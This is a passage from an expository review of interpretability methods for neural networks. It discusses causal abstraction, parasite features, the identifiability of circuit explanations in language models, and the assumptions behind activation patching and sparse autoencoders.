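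In one case, the flexible map did no better than rotations. Both stayed around 50% for the hierarchical equality algorithm that copies x1. According to the theorem, a perfect map should exist if the assumptions hold. Further experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that the MLP's activations do contain x1 and that their reversible network was too small to use it.

### Replies to the theorem

The failure to find a map for that algorithm illustrates the most direct reply to the theorem, which Sutter and colleagues make themselves. The theorem proves that a map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from a limited number of examples or that the map will work on new inputs. The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting because it requires perfect knowledge of the network and every input.

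They tested this on IOI by training the map on sentences with one set of names and testing it on sentences with different names. IIA was low. A map that had located a real variable for the order of the names should work with any names, so this is good evidence that the flexible map had memorised something about the training names. Researchers can use this test in practice, but they have to know which kind of new data will expose a bad map. The same maps had passed the usual check on held-out data, which used new examples but no new names.

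Philosophers had a similar argument about physical systems decades before the theorem. An early proposal held that a physical system runs a computation if some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states so that the transitions match. On this view a rock might run a chess program. As it warms in the sun it passes through a series of temperatures, and somebody could label the first with the program's first state, the second with its second, and so on. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that triviality arguments like this one convinced many philosophers that the criteria had to be stricter. David Chalmers required that the system divide into parts whose causal relations to one another mirror those in the computation. The rock fails this test because nothing about it determines what the program would have done if the opponent had made another move.

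Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement more exact by comparing what the network and the algorithm would do under matched interventions. Sutter and colleagues prove that the requirement becomes trivial again when the choice of map also determines what counts as a part of the network. In the XOR example, the two coordinates divided the layer in a way unrelated to how the network used it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard defend causal abstraction as an account of what it takes to run a computation, but they warn that loose constraints on the mapping may allow too many claims about what a system represents. They argue that the question of which mappings to admit is best explored in connection with generalization and prediction. The experiment with new names fits this advice well because it relies on evidence rather than the definition to assess a mapping. A mapping counts for much more if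 it keeps predicting correctly on new kinds of input than if it merely exists.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Allowing only linear maps blocks the trick in the XOR example. Swapping one coordinate under a linear map adds a vector to the base activations, and exchanging the base and the source reverses that vector. If the false explanation were right, copying q from the run on (0, 0) into the run on (1, 1) would give an output of 1, and the reverse swap would give 0. But the two activations are equal in both base runs, so the two swaps separate them by the same distance in opposite directions. The network's output depends only on that distance, so it is the same for both swaps, and one of the predictions fails.

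This remedy assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that networks store their variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite a growing number of apparent exceptions, including recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly and language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The circle is not a clear exception, because it lies in a plane that a rotation can isolate, so a linear map with two coordinates could still capture the days of the week. But networks apply non-linear functions at every layer, and we have no strong reason in advance to expect them to store everything linearly.

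Researchers therefore face what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. They may miss variables that the network uses if they allow only linear maps, but they can find variables that it doesn't use if they allow any map. They could compromise by preferring simpler maps and accepting somewhat lower scores, but there is no principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map.

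Results from the 410M Pythia model show how hard it is to choose between maps. The model only begins to do the IOI task at about training step 3,000, but the most flexible map had a nearly perfect IIA at every step, including the first. The linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the linear map was tracking something real, but say that they cannot justify this formally. They also found that the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task by itself. They advise researchers to decide case by case, and to use linear maps where there is reason to think that the network stores the variable linearly.

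### Dormant pathways

Concerns about linear maps predate the theorem. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" that can arise with only a single direction in a network's activations. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains the illusion as a combination of two directions, one that doesn't affect the network's output and one that is normally inactive.

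Suppose a layer contains two activations, c and d. c is −2 or 2 depending on some property of the input, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use d, and a large enough value of d pushes the answer towards "yes" or "no", depending on its sign. But d is always 0 on ordinary inputs, so the network computes its answers from other activations.

Swapping c between two inputs has no effect because the output doesn't depend on it, and swapping d has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. But DAS may choose a coordinate at 45 degrees to both. If the base has c = −2 and the source has c = 2, swapping this coordinate adds 2 to both c and d. This makes d equal to 2, which changes the answer to "yes". In the opposite direction, d becomes −2 and the answer changes to "no". The output follows the source because the swap moves information from c, which the network ignores, into d, a pathway it wasn't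 using. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the network stores the property in this coordinate.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in the same year that a patch may legitimately involve activations that later layers ignore. According to Sutter, Yao and colleagues, they argued that a network may store a real variable at an angle to the directions that later layers ignore. Suppose c and d are both −1 when the property is absent and both 1 when it is present, and later layers read only d. The network then stores the property along the 45-degree direction between c and d, and swapping along that direction is the right test. But someone could still split that direction into an ignored part, c, and an effective part, d, and call the result an illusion.

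The reply is correct about this second network, where d varies with the input during ordinary runs, but it doesn't justify the explanation of the first, where d never varies. A researcher can check this by recording d. The disagreement also depends partly on what people want from a causal claim, as Wu and colleagues noted. If an explanation has to be true of the network's normal operation, a patch through a dormant pathway doesn't support it. Someone who only wants a reliable way to control the output may not mind that the pathway is normally dormant.

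### Parasite features

The check on dormant pathways would not catch errors in which both directions are active in normal operation. Sutter, Yao and colleagues introduce this kind of error with a thought experiment about a language model that handles English verbs correctly, continuing "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". They add one neuron to some layer. It records the gender of the subject and has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one on every input.

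For example, suppose the gender neuron is −2 for a masculine subject and 2 for a feminine one. Suppose also that another direction in the layer carries grammatical number, with −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and that the model writes "are" whenever the value on this direction is above 0.

| Run | Gender neuron | Number direction | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −2 | −1 | is |
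| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | 2 | −1 | is |
| Base with the 45-degree coordinate from the source | 0 | 1 | are |

Swapping in the coordinate from "woman" gives a plural verb. A researcher who saw only this result might wrongly conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are". But the gender neuron is inert by construction, and the number direction had the same value in both sentences. Unlike d in the earlier example, the number direction isn't dormant, since the model relies on it for every sentence with a plural subject.

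Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a result a parasite feature. It needs two directions that operate independently in the model:

- A *discriminative direction* separates the inputs. Every input with the property lies beyond some threshold on one side, and every input without it lies beyond the same threshold on the other.
- A *steering direction* controls the output. Whenever the activations lie far enough along it, the model shows a certain behaviour, and far enough the other way, it shows the opposite behaviour.

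The alignment map reads the difference between the base and the source along the discriminative direction and writes it into the steering direction. A general linear map can also amplify the difference. Let k be how far the swap moves the activations along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative direction. A parasite feature passes only if k satisfies two conditions.

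If the base and the source differ in the property, the swap must change the behaviour. The two groups of inputs are at least 2D apart along the discriminative direction, where D is the threshold that separates them. If ordinary activations lie at most M along the steering direction in either direction, and the behaviour switches at a threshold T, then a value of k with k × 2D > M + T is enough. If the base and the source agree in the property, the swap must leave the behaviour alone. Inputs in the same group differ by at most S along the discriminative direction, and ordinary activations stay at least G away from the steering thresholds, so k × S < G is enough. A suitable k exists when

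G / S > (M + T) / 2D.

The condition is easy to meet when each group is tightly clustered, because S is then small. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that when the condition holds, a linear map can align the false algorithm with the network. A rotation is more constrained because it reads and writes along the same direction and cannot amplify, so their theorem for rotations requires D > M + T and a limit on how much inputs in the same group may vary. In the example with the gender neuron, D is 2, M is 1 and T is 0, so a rotation was enough. If the neuron had taken the values −1 and 1, the swap would have moved the number direction only to 0, which is on the boundary.

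This account is weakest in requiring that the two directions operate independently. Sutter, Yao and colleagues say they use the idea of independence informally. They generally consider it sufficient that the directions concern unrelated properties, such as gender and number, or that moving along one does not affect the boundary that the other controls. But a researcher with a plausible hypothesis may find both conditions hard to establish.

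### Agreement and addition

This result can also occur in a language model without an added inert neuron. In their first experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained alignment maps on an unmodified model, Pythia-1B, to make feminine subjects produce plural verbs and masculine subjects produce singular ones. They used 400 pairs of sentences for training and 50 for testing. One kind of map was a rotation, and the other was a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible.

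The more flexible map had strong effects across the model's layers. The rotation had some effect, but less consistently. Tests on two other models showed that the size of the difference depended on the model. The score in the next table is the natural logarithm of the factor by which a swap multiplies the odds of the intended verb, so a score of 2.5 means the odds rose about 12-fold.

| Model | Best score with a rotation | Best score with the more flexible map |
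|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 2.83 |

For comparison, the more flexible map reached 4.3 in Pythia-1B when used to look for real agreement, where the verb is singular or plural to match its subject.

Researchers would not propose that gender controls verb number, so this parasite would not mislead them. The second experiment matters more because other researchers had seriously proposed its variable. When people add 27 and 64 on paper, they add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. MIB, a 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods, suggested that a language model might have a variable for the carried 1. If so, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81.

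The model, Llama 3.1 8B, gets more than 99% of such sums right. Rotations failed to find the variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that changed the answers as predicted. This could easily have passed for a discovery. Sutter, Yao and colleagues give three reasons to think the variable is a parasite.

The most persuasive reason to doubt this evidence is that the map also succeeds when trained on rules that no reasonable method of addition uses. For example, it can be trained to use the presence or absence of a carry to change the answer by 3 instead of 10, so that 91 becomes 88. For every amount from 1 to 9, the swaps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. The map can apparently connect the carry to almost any change in the answer, so its success with 10 is not much evidence that the model makes that connection.

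They also placed test prompts at points throughout the plane of the two coordinates that the method had found, and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For real subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

Finally, they removed the two coordinates from the model's activations. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, whereas removing two random coordinates left it at 99.12%, give or take 0.13 points. If the model needed these coordinates to carry the one, its accuracy should have fallen much further. However, the drop was larger than the variation among the random removals, so the coordinates may contribute slightly. Language models can also compensate for a missing part, as the researchers acknowledge, so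 a small drop is only weak evidence that the model doesn't need the coordinates.

These results are good evidence that this variable is spurious, but they do not rule out that the model has a variable for the carried one. Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out that the model may store it non-linearly, in a form that none of their maps could find.

### Why linear maps do not remove the problem

The map for the XOR network held an arbitrary table of answers, which a linear map cannot do. A linear map can still create a parasite feature by connecting a direction in the network that separates inputs to another that affects outputs. A large model has many of both. Limiting the map to rotations reduces the number of usable pairs, and it blocked the false variable in the addition task. In GPT-2 Medium, however, rotations linked gender to verb number about as well as more flexible maps did. Sutter,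 Yao and colleagues leave open why the models differ.

Researchers who restrict the map to rotations also face pressure to loosen that restriction. When a rotation fails to find a plausible variable, as it did for the carried one, trying a richer map is reasonable because the variable may exist in a form that rotations can't isolate. But a richer map is also better at making parasites, and a high IIA doesn't distinguish a parasite from a real variable.

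Testing on new inputs helped less in another experiment than it did against the flexible maps for IOI. Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the sentiment. They trained a map to make the sentence's topic control the answer, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative, regardless of the adjectives. When they tested the map on nouns and adjectives that were not in the training data, swapping the topic still made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other one. The map had connected the model's general distinction between food and entertainment to its general control over sentiment, and both carry over to new words.

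## Whether the evidence singles out one explanation

A researcher who screens out parasite features and overly flexible maps may still have several explanations that pass every test. The evidence then gives her no reason to prefer one over the others. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability.

Suppose an instrument measures only the sum of two unknown numbers, a + b, and the sum is 10. Then a = 4 and b = 6 fit the data perfectly, but so do a = 7 and b = 3. More readings would reduce ordinary uncertainty about the sum, but they would not separate these pairs, so a + b is identifiable from such data while a and b are not. Finding a and b requires another measurement, such as a − b, or an assumption, such as a = b.

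### Identifiability of explanations

Méloux and colleagues apply the idea to neural networks. They fix the behaviour to explain and the standards an explanation must meet, then ask whether exactly one explanation meets them. If two incompatible explanations do, the standards do not identify a single explanation.

They call two explanations incompatible if both have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. The two algorithms for XOR are incompatible in this sense when a researcher assigns both to the same two neurons. But descriptions at different levels of detail can both be true, like the hierarchical equality algorithms with one and with two intermediate variables.

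*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a more formal definition. An interpretability task consists of a weighted set of questions about the network (such as what it outputs after a certain intervention), a set of admissible explanations, and a measure of error, D. The expected error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

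The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest L, apart from differences that the researcher has declared harmless in advance.

For the XOR network that runs algorithm B, the false explanation (algorithm A, with q in neuron 1) predicted the wrong output for six of the twelve transplants. If the task uses all twelve as questions, the false explanation has an error of 0.5 and the true one 0, so the task singles out the true one of the two. If it uses only the six on which their predictions agree, both errors are 0 and the task singles out neither. Removing questions can't break a tie between explanations that predict every output correctly.

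### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network on XOR. It had two layers of three neurons between the inputs and the output, so it was small enough to search almost completely. They searched using researchers' two usual approaches, one starting from a circuit and the other from an algorithm.

Starting from circuits, they ran every possible part of the network by itself and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then went through each of these circuits layer by layer and listed every logic gate that fitted each neuron's activations, given the gates they had assigned to the neurons before it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

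When they started from algorithms, they tested only two candidates, trying every way of assigning each one's variables to groups of neurons. They found 159 minimal mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

A second XOR network of the same size, which Méloux and colleagues describe in more detail, helps to explain these numbers. One of its circuits has 24 interpretations. They differ partly because a certain neuron in the second layer has three levels of activation. It is lowest when both inputs are on, higher when neither is on, and highest when exactly one is on. A researcher can draw the line between "off" and "on" in either gap:

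| Where she draws the line | When the neuron is "on" | One gate that then fits the output neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Lower gap | unless both inputs are on | ignores this neuron and inverts another one |
| Upper gap | when exactly one input is on | copies this neuron |

Both readings fit every ordinary run, but they predict different results for interventions. If a researcher copies this neuron's activation from a run on (0, 1) into a run on (0, 0), the output should stay 0 under the first reading and become 1 under the second, so this swap would refute at least one of them. The interpretation step in the circuit search uses only ordinary runs, so the 45,543 interpretations are weak evidence that causal tests fail to single out one explanation. The 159 mappings are stronger evidence because each of them passed every swap.

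Even so, not all of the mappings are real rivals. In the second network, four of the 56 candidate formulas for XOR had a total of 12 mappings with perfect scores. One formula is NOT (x AND y) AND (x OR y), and another is NOT ((x AND y) OR NOT (x OR y)). They differ only in which values of the intermediate variables count as 1, and their mappings use the same neurons. Anyone who considers this relabelling harmless can treat them as one formula. But each of the two has two mappings, which put x OR y (or its negation) in different neurons, so there are still two mappings to choose between.

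### What makes the number grow or shrink

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks trained to compute a single logic gate, with two to five neurons in each middle layer. The table shows the median number of explanations, leaving out networks for which they found none.

| Search | Two neurons per layer | Five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretations of circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
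| Minimal mappings of algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

The circuit counts are too low, because the search skipped circuits that used more than about 70% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Training on more tasks had the opposite effect. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell significantly from one gate to four, with no further significant change at five or six. They had expected a decrease because a network trained on more tasks should use its activations more efficiently. This is somewhat encouraging for language models, which learn a huge number of tasks, but they are also much larger, and the toy experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

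For a test on real data, they trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They split off its last layers, which had the same shape as a small XOR network with three inputs, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the behaviour of those layers. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209. The result shows that the problem isn't limited to logic gates, but it is weaker evidence about large networks because the part they searched was tiny.

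### Groups of neurons in language models

Toy networks may be misleading, and nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can search a small part of one exhaustively. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) searched all 2^12 = 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons.

In a demonstration, the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B, and the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. The demonstration shows that the group matters, but not how many of the 18 neurons are necessary or whether other neurons could have the same effect.

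Yavuz tested three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on questions that take two steps to answer, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step gives Simba and the second gives Scar. The experiment included only questions that the model answered correctly. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons whose activations strongly affected the answer, then replaced those activations with the ones from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer counted as flipped if the model then scored Simba above Scar.

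| Model | Questions tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Flipped by 12 random neurons | Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 0 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 0 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 0 | 7 of 8 |

Flipping an answer rarely required the whole group. The smallest subset that worked ranged from one neuron to eight, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 flipped cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer on their own. A researcher who found either subset could have reported it as "the" neurons responsible.

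Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, which is how much higher the model scores the right answer than the answer to the first step. Two non-overlapping subsets that each flipped the answer existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 cases with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the data and describes the result as exploratory. The high-margin and low-margin cases also involved different questions.

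Simple arithmetic could explain much of this link, because Yavuz found that the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, so two groups of five with no neurons in common can each do it. If the margin is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine overlap. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases. Finding two separate subsets therefore refutes the claim that either one is indispensable, but it doesn't show that the model has two mechanisms or that two algorithms explain it equally well.

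The study has other limits, most of which Yavuz points out. It is small, and Yavuz intervened only at the last token of the prompt, didn't try to recover full circuits, and considered only 12 neurons, selected in advance. The positive findings are still fairly safe, because searching more neurons can't remove a pair of subsets that already exists. The nine cases without a separate pair are less secure, because neurons outside the 12 might have supplied one.

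### Different circuits for the same task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched the language model GPT-2 for whole circuits that could perform a task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its connections. For indirect object identification (IOI), where the model has to choose the right one of two names, this produced two circuits, both 100% accurate. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, or 4.1% of all the connections in either circuit. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

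In 20 runs of this search on IOI, the circuits used 7,382 different connections in total, only 11 of which appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no single mechanism for the task and that each circuit is one of many ways to carry it out. They also offer a proof that such alternative circuits should be common in large models. If each connection adds a small amount to the model's preference for an answer, then a circuit's output is roughly a sum. Even 20 connections have about a million subsets, so many different subsets have nearly the same sum. Small differences between the sums don't matter as long as the right answer scores clearly higher than the others.

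Their own results make this conclusion less certain. The 11 connections that all 20 circuits shared were more than 90% accurate by themselves, as one would expect if the model had a small common mechanism and the searches added different extra connections to it.

Chen and colleagues anticipate this reply. They reduced the 11 connections to three, which still gave 86.7% accuracy, and tested whether the model could do without them. Removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When they barred all three from the search, it no longer found good circuits for the whole task, though it did when they split the task by the order of the names in the sentence. So none of the three connections is indispensable on its own, but together they seem important for the task as a whole. There is strong evidence against a unique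 circuit but mixed evidence against a common core.

Different circuits may also carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a task in which a model sees a sequence of words, followed by the start of the same sequence, and has to continue it. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rarer words for others. The circuits looked specialised, since in the largest model those for words of different frequency shared on average only 37% of their combined connections.

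When Makou and colleagues tested the circuits on other words, the apparent specialisation mostly disappeared. Connections found only in one frequency group's circuits helped almost as much on the other groups. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between common and rare words also showed no evidence of separate mechanisms. Even repeated searches with words of the same frequency found different circuits, which overlapped by 39% in the largest model.

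A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models to use two different rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer, and their method detected the difference. They didn't check whether the circuits differed in finer details, such as what happens at each position in the text. Their finding of no difference may also not hold for every set of circuits, since *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

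These studies address only part of the problem that Méloux and colleagues described, because a circuit doesn't specify an algorithm. The language-model results are good evidence that circuit tests don't identify a unique location, but much weaker evidence about how many incompatible algorithms would fit a language model equally well.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, as scientists often do, doesn't always leave a researcher with only one explanation of a network. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity and sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that a researcher should reject an explanation just because it needs one more neuron than a completely different one.

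It also isn't clear how to measure simplicity. If AND, OR and NOT each count as one operation, algorithm A for XOR takes four operations and algorithm B takes five. If "AND NOT" counts as a single operation, each takes three. The first way of counting would favour algorithm A even for the network whose weights implement algorithm B.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which no reasonable measure of simplicity would help. Two components, A and B, copy the same input, and either one is enough to turn the output on, like the two attention heads that could each supply the correct name. A alone, B alone, and both together all pass a circuit test. Preferring smaller circuits rules out "both together", although that is the correct description, and leaves A and B tied. Since A and B play the same role, any rule that favours one is arbitrary.

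The researcher can resolve this case with a better experiment that switches off one component at a time. If the input is on and she switches off only A, the output stays on, which contradicts the explanation that uses A alone. Switching off only B rules out the explanation that uses B alone. Only the explanation that uses both components remains, so she doesn't need to choose one on the basis of simplicity.

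Simplicity can be useful when no better experiment is available, for example to rule out a map with thousands of free parameters. A researcher who has independent reasons to think that training favours simple algorithms could also count simplicity as evidence. But she should report that belief about training as an assumption, because the interventions haven't shown that the simpler explanation is true.

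### Accepting several explanations

Another response is to report every explanation that fits the evidence equally well, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends when researchers cannot identify a unique one. If a method returns only one of these explanations, its users cannot see that the choice was arbitrary.

Reporting the set is informative because its members may all have something in common. In the statistical example, nobody can determine a or b, but every possible pair sums to 10. Similarly, a researcher who can't tell which of two neurons carries x OR y may still know that the network computes x OR y somewhere in its first layer. That is a weaker claim than a full mechanistic explanation, but the evidence supports it. The set may be too large to list, as it would be for a network with 910,000 interpretations. The researcher then has to find out what the members have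 in common without examining each one.

Evidence may not be enough to decide between theories, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. They suggest that explanations of neural networks might be underdetermined too.

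The comparison only partly fits. No experiment can distinguish two theories that make all the same predictions, but many rival explanations of a network predict different results for some intervention that nobody has tried yet, as the two readings of the second-layer neuron did. Researchers can run almost any intervention on a network, so this kind of underdetermination is often temporary. A large network allows too many interventions to try them all, though, and researchers may not know which one would separate the remaining candidates. Méloux and colleagues also cite theoretical results showing that some questions about a network's internal structure are computationally very hard, so full access to the network doesn't guarantee an answer.

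Someone who believes that each network really runs one particular algorithm has no reason to be satisfied with a set of candidates. Identifiability is just as important on this view because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, recovering the true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out.

### Requiring only prediction and control

Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, or even true, as long as it serves its purpose, which is usually to predict or change the network's behaviour. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues relied partly on this view when they defended distributed alignment search against the objection about dormant pathways.

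The best argument for the pragmatic view is that many disagreements between explanations make no practical difference. Someone who needs only the sum a + b does not need to know a. Similarly, if two circuits both let an engineer correct a model's mistakes on all the inputs she cares about, she can use either one without working out which is correct. It is also easier to check whether an explanation is useful than whether it is true. The engineer can apply the correction to new inputs and count how often it works, but nobody can compare an explanation directly with the "true algorithm" of a language model.

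On the pragmatic view, people may choose different purposes, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that once they have specified the questions, the admissible explanations and the measure of error, it is an objective matter which explanation does best. The paper is sympathetic to the pragmatic view, but adds that a result that looks useful still needs controls and an estimate of its uncertainty.

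However, an explanation can let researchers control a model without correctly predicting its ordinary behaviour. The parasite features that connected a subject's gender to the number of its verb let researchers control the verb. But someone who used them to predict ordinary behaviour would expect the model to write "the woman are", which it doesn't do. Researchers who use a pragmatic standard therefore have to specify which kind of success they require and on which inputs. Two explanations that work equally well on the tested inputs may make completely different predictions on other inputs, in which case the choice between them matters.

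The pragmatic standard is least adequate when someone needs to know that a network does not do something. Suppose a developer wants to remove a dangerous ability from a language model and finds a circuit that can produce it. The developer can use the circuit to predict the behaviour and to turn it on. But if the model has a second circuit for the same ability, disabling the first may leave the ability intact, as with the system that needed only one of its two components. The developer has to rule out alternatives, and a useful explanation is not evidence that no others exist.

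A similar problem arises in an audit when a bank wants to show that its loan model does not use an applicant's sex. The model might decide directly from income and postcode, or it might infer the applicant's sex from them and then use that. Both explanations might predict every decision in the bank's records, so predicting those decisions isn't enough to show the auditor which computation the model performs.

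## The assumptions a causal claim depends on

In the earlier example of an instrument that measures only a + b, a researcher can still work out a and b if she assumes they are equal, but her answer is correct only if they are. An identification assumption is a condition like this one that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from the measurements. Causal conclusions about neural networks also depend on such assumptions, although researchers rarely list them.

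Economists have argued for decades about the assumptions behind their causal claims. Suppose people who took a training course earn £3,000 a year more than people who did not. The course explains the difference only if the two groups would otherwise have earned the same, and we can't tell that from their earnings alone. This problem doesn't arise with a neural network, because the experimenter sets the activations herself and can run the same input with and without the change. She therefore knows exactly how much the change affected the output. But she still needs assumptions to infer from this effect how the network computes its answer when nobody interferes.

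### Three assumptions behind activation patching

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three assumptions that researchers make when they draw conclusions from activation patching:

- The intervention does not activate a parallel pathway.
- The tested parts account for all the relevant paths.
- The metric captures the behaviour that the researcher wants to explain.

A small invented model shows how each assumption can fail. The model chooses between two names, and its preference for the right one is the sum of the contributions of three attention heads. Head A normally contributes 2 and head B contributes 1. Head C is a backup that contributes nothing when A contributes 2 but makes up the difference when A contributes less. The model answers correctly if the total is above 0.

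| Experiment | A | B | C | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | right |
| Remove A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | right |
| Remove A, hold C at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | right |
| Keep only A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | right |

Head A supplies two thirds of the total in every ordinary run, but removing it activates head C, which the model wasn't using before, and the total stays at 3. A researcher might therefore conclude that the model doesn't use A. If she holds C at its usual value while removing A, the total falls to 1, revealing A's contribution. A parallel pathway can also make an unused part look important, as the dormant pathways did.

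Suppose a researcher claims that head A is the model's mechanism for this task. A produces the right answer by itself, so it passes a simple circuit test. But B also produces the right answer when A is removed and C is held at 0. The researcher's claim leaves out a path that contributes to every ordinary answer.

The choice of metric matters. The model's answer is right in all four rows, so if she had measured only accuracy, she would have found no effect of removing A, even with C held fixed. The difference between the model's ratings of the two names is more sensitive, but it can also miss a change in the answer. Suppose the model rates "Mary" at 10, "John" at 7 and "the" at 4, and an intervention changes these ratings to 5, 2 and 8. The difference between the names is still 3, but the model now writes "the".

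A researcher can check each of these assumptions to some extent by recording the other heads during the intervention, removing parts in combination, and looking at the model's ratings for all words instead of two. She can't try every combination in a large model, so the second assumption will usually remain partly untested.

### Sparse autoencoders

Activation patching needs parts to patch, and single neurons are often a poor choice because one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of another network. It approximates a list of activations, x, as a weighted sum of directions from a fixed dictionary, with most of the weights at zero:

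f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f contains the weights, x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and σ makes the weights nonnegative and sets most of them to zero. Training reduces ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f), where S penalizes using many directions at once and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each direction, together with the rule for its weight, is called a latent or a feature.

A feature might be active mainly on text about Albert Einstein, and increasing its weight might make a language model mention him. This would show that the feature's direction affects the output. Lin and Liu argue that a researcher has to make four more assumptions to conclude that the network itself has an "Einstein" variable: that the dictionary recovers the network's real units, that the feature has no simpler parts, that it stands for one concept, and that the dictionary contains everything causally relevant.

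Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found evidence against two of these assumptions in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, where they compared dictionaries of different sizes, mostly for GPT-2 small. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature had added something new, and if it got worse, the feature mostly duplicated what was already there. They couldn't test every combination, so as a shortcut they counted a feature as new if no direction in the smaller dictionary was similar enough to its own.

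By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, or about 43%, had no close match in a dictionary of 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Lin and Liu put the unmatched share at about one third, which is too low for this pair. Chance differences between training runs can't explain most of the gap, because dictionaries of the same size shared 94% of their features.

A dictionary half the size can be expected to leave things out. The other finding is more of a problem because it suggests that making the dictionary larger doesn't simply fill the gaps. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have one feature for each colour and each shape, so two of its six features are active for a blue square. A larger one can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so only one is active. The sparsity penalty favours the larger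 dictionary, even though "blue square" can be broken down into a colour and a shape.

Leask and colleagues looked for smaller parts within SAE features by training a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. The Einstein feature broke down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 features, a language model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the directions, so its parts don't fully replace the original features.

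Lin and Liu conclude from these results that the assumption of a recoverable dictionary fails, and suggest that without a privileged set of units the features would be arbitrary up to rotation. This goes too far, because arbitrary rotations would not agree on 94% of their directions. However, the agreement may only show that the same training objective tends to produce the same directions. Leask and colleagues conclude more modestly that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit their task, and leave open whether a network has one correct set of units.

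### What papers say about their assumptions

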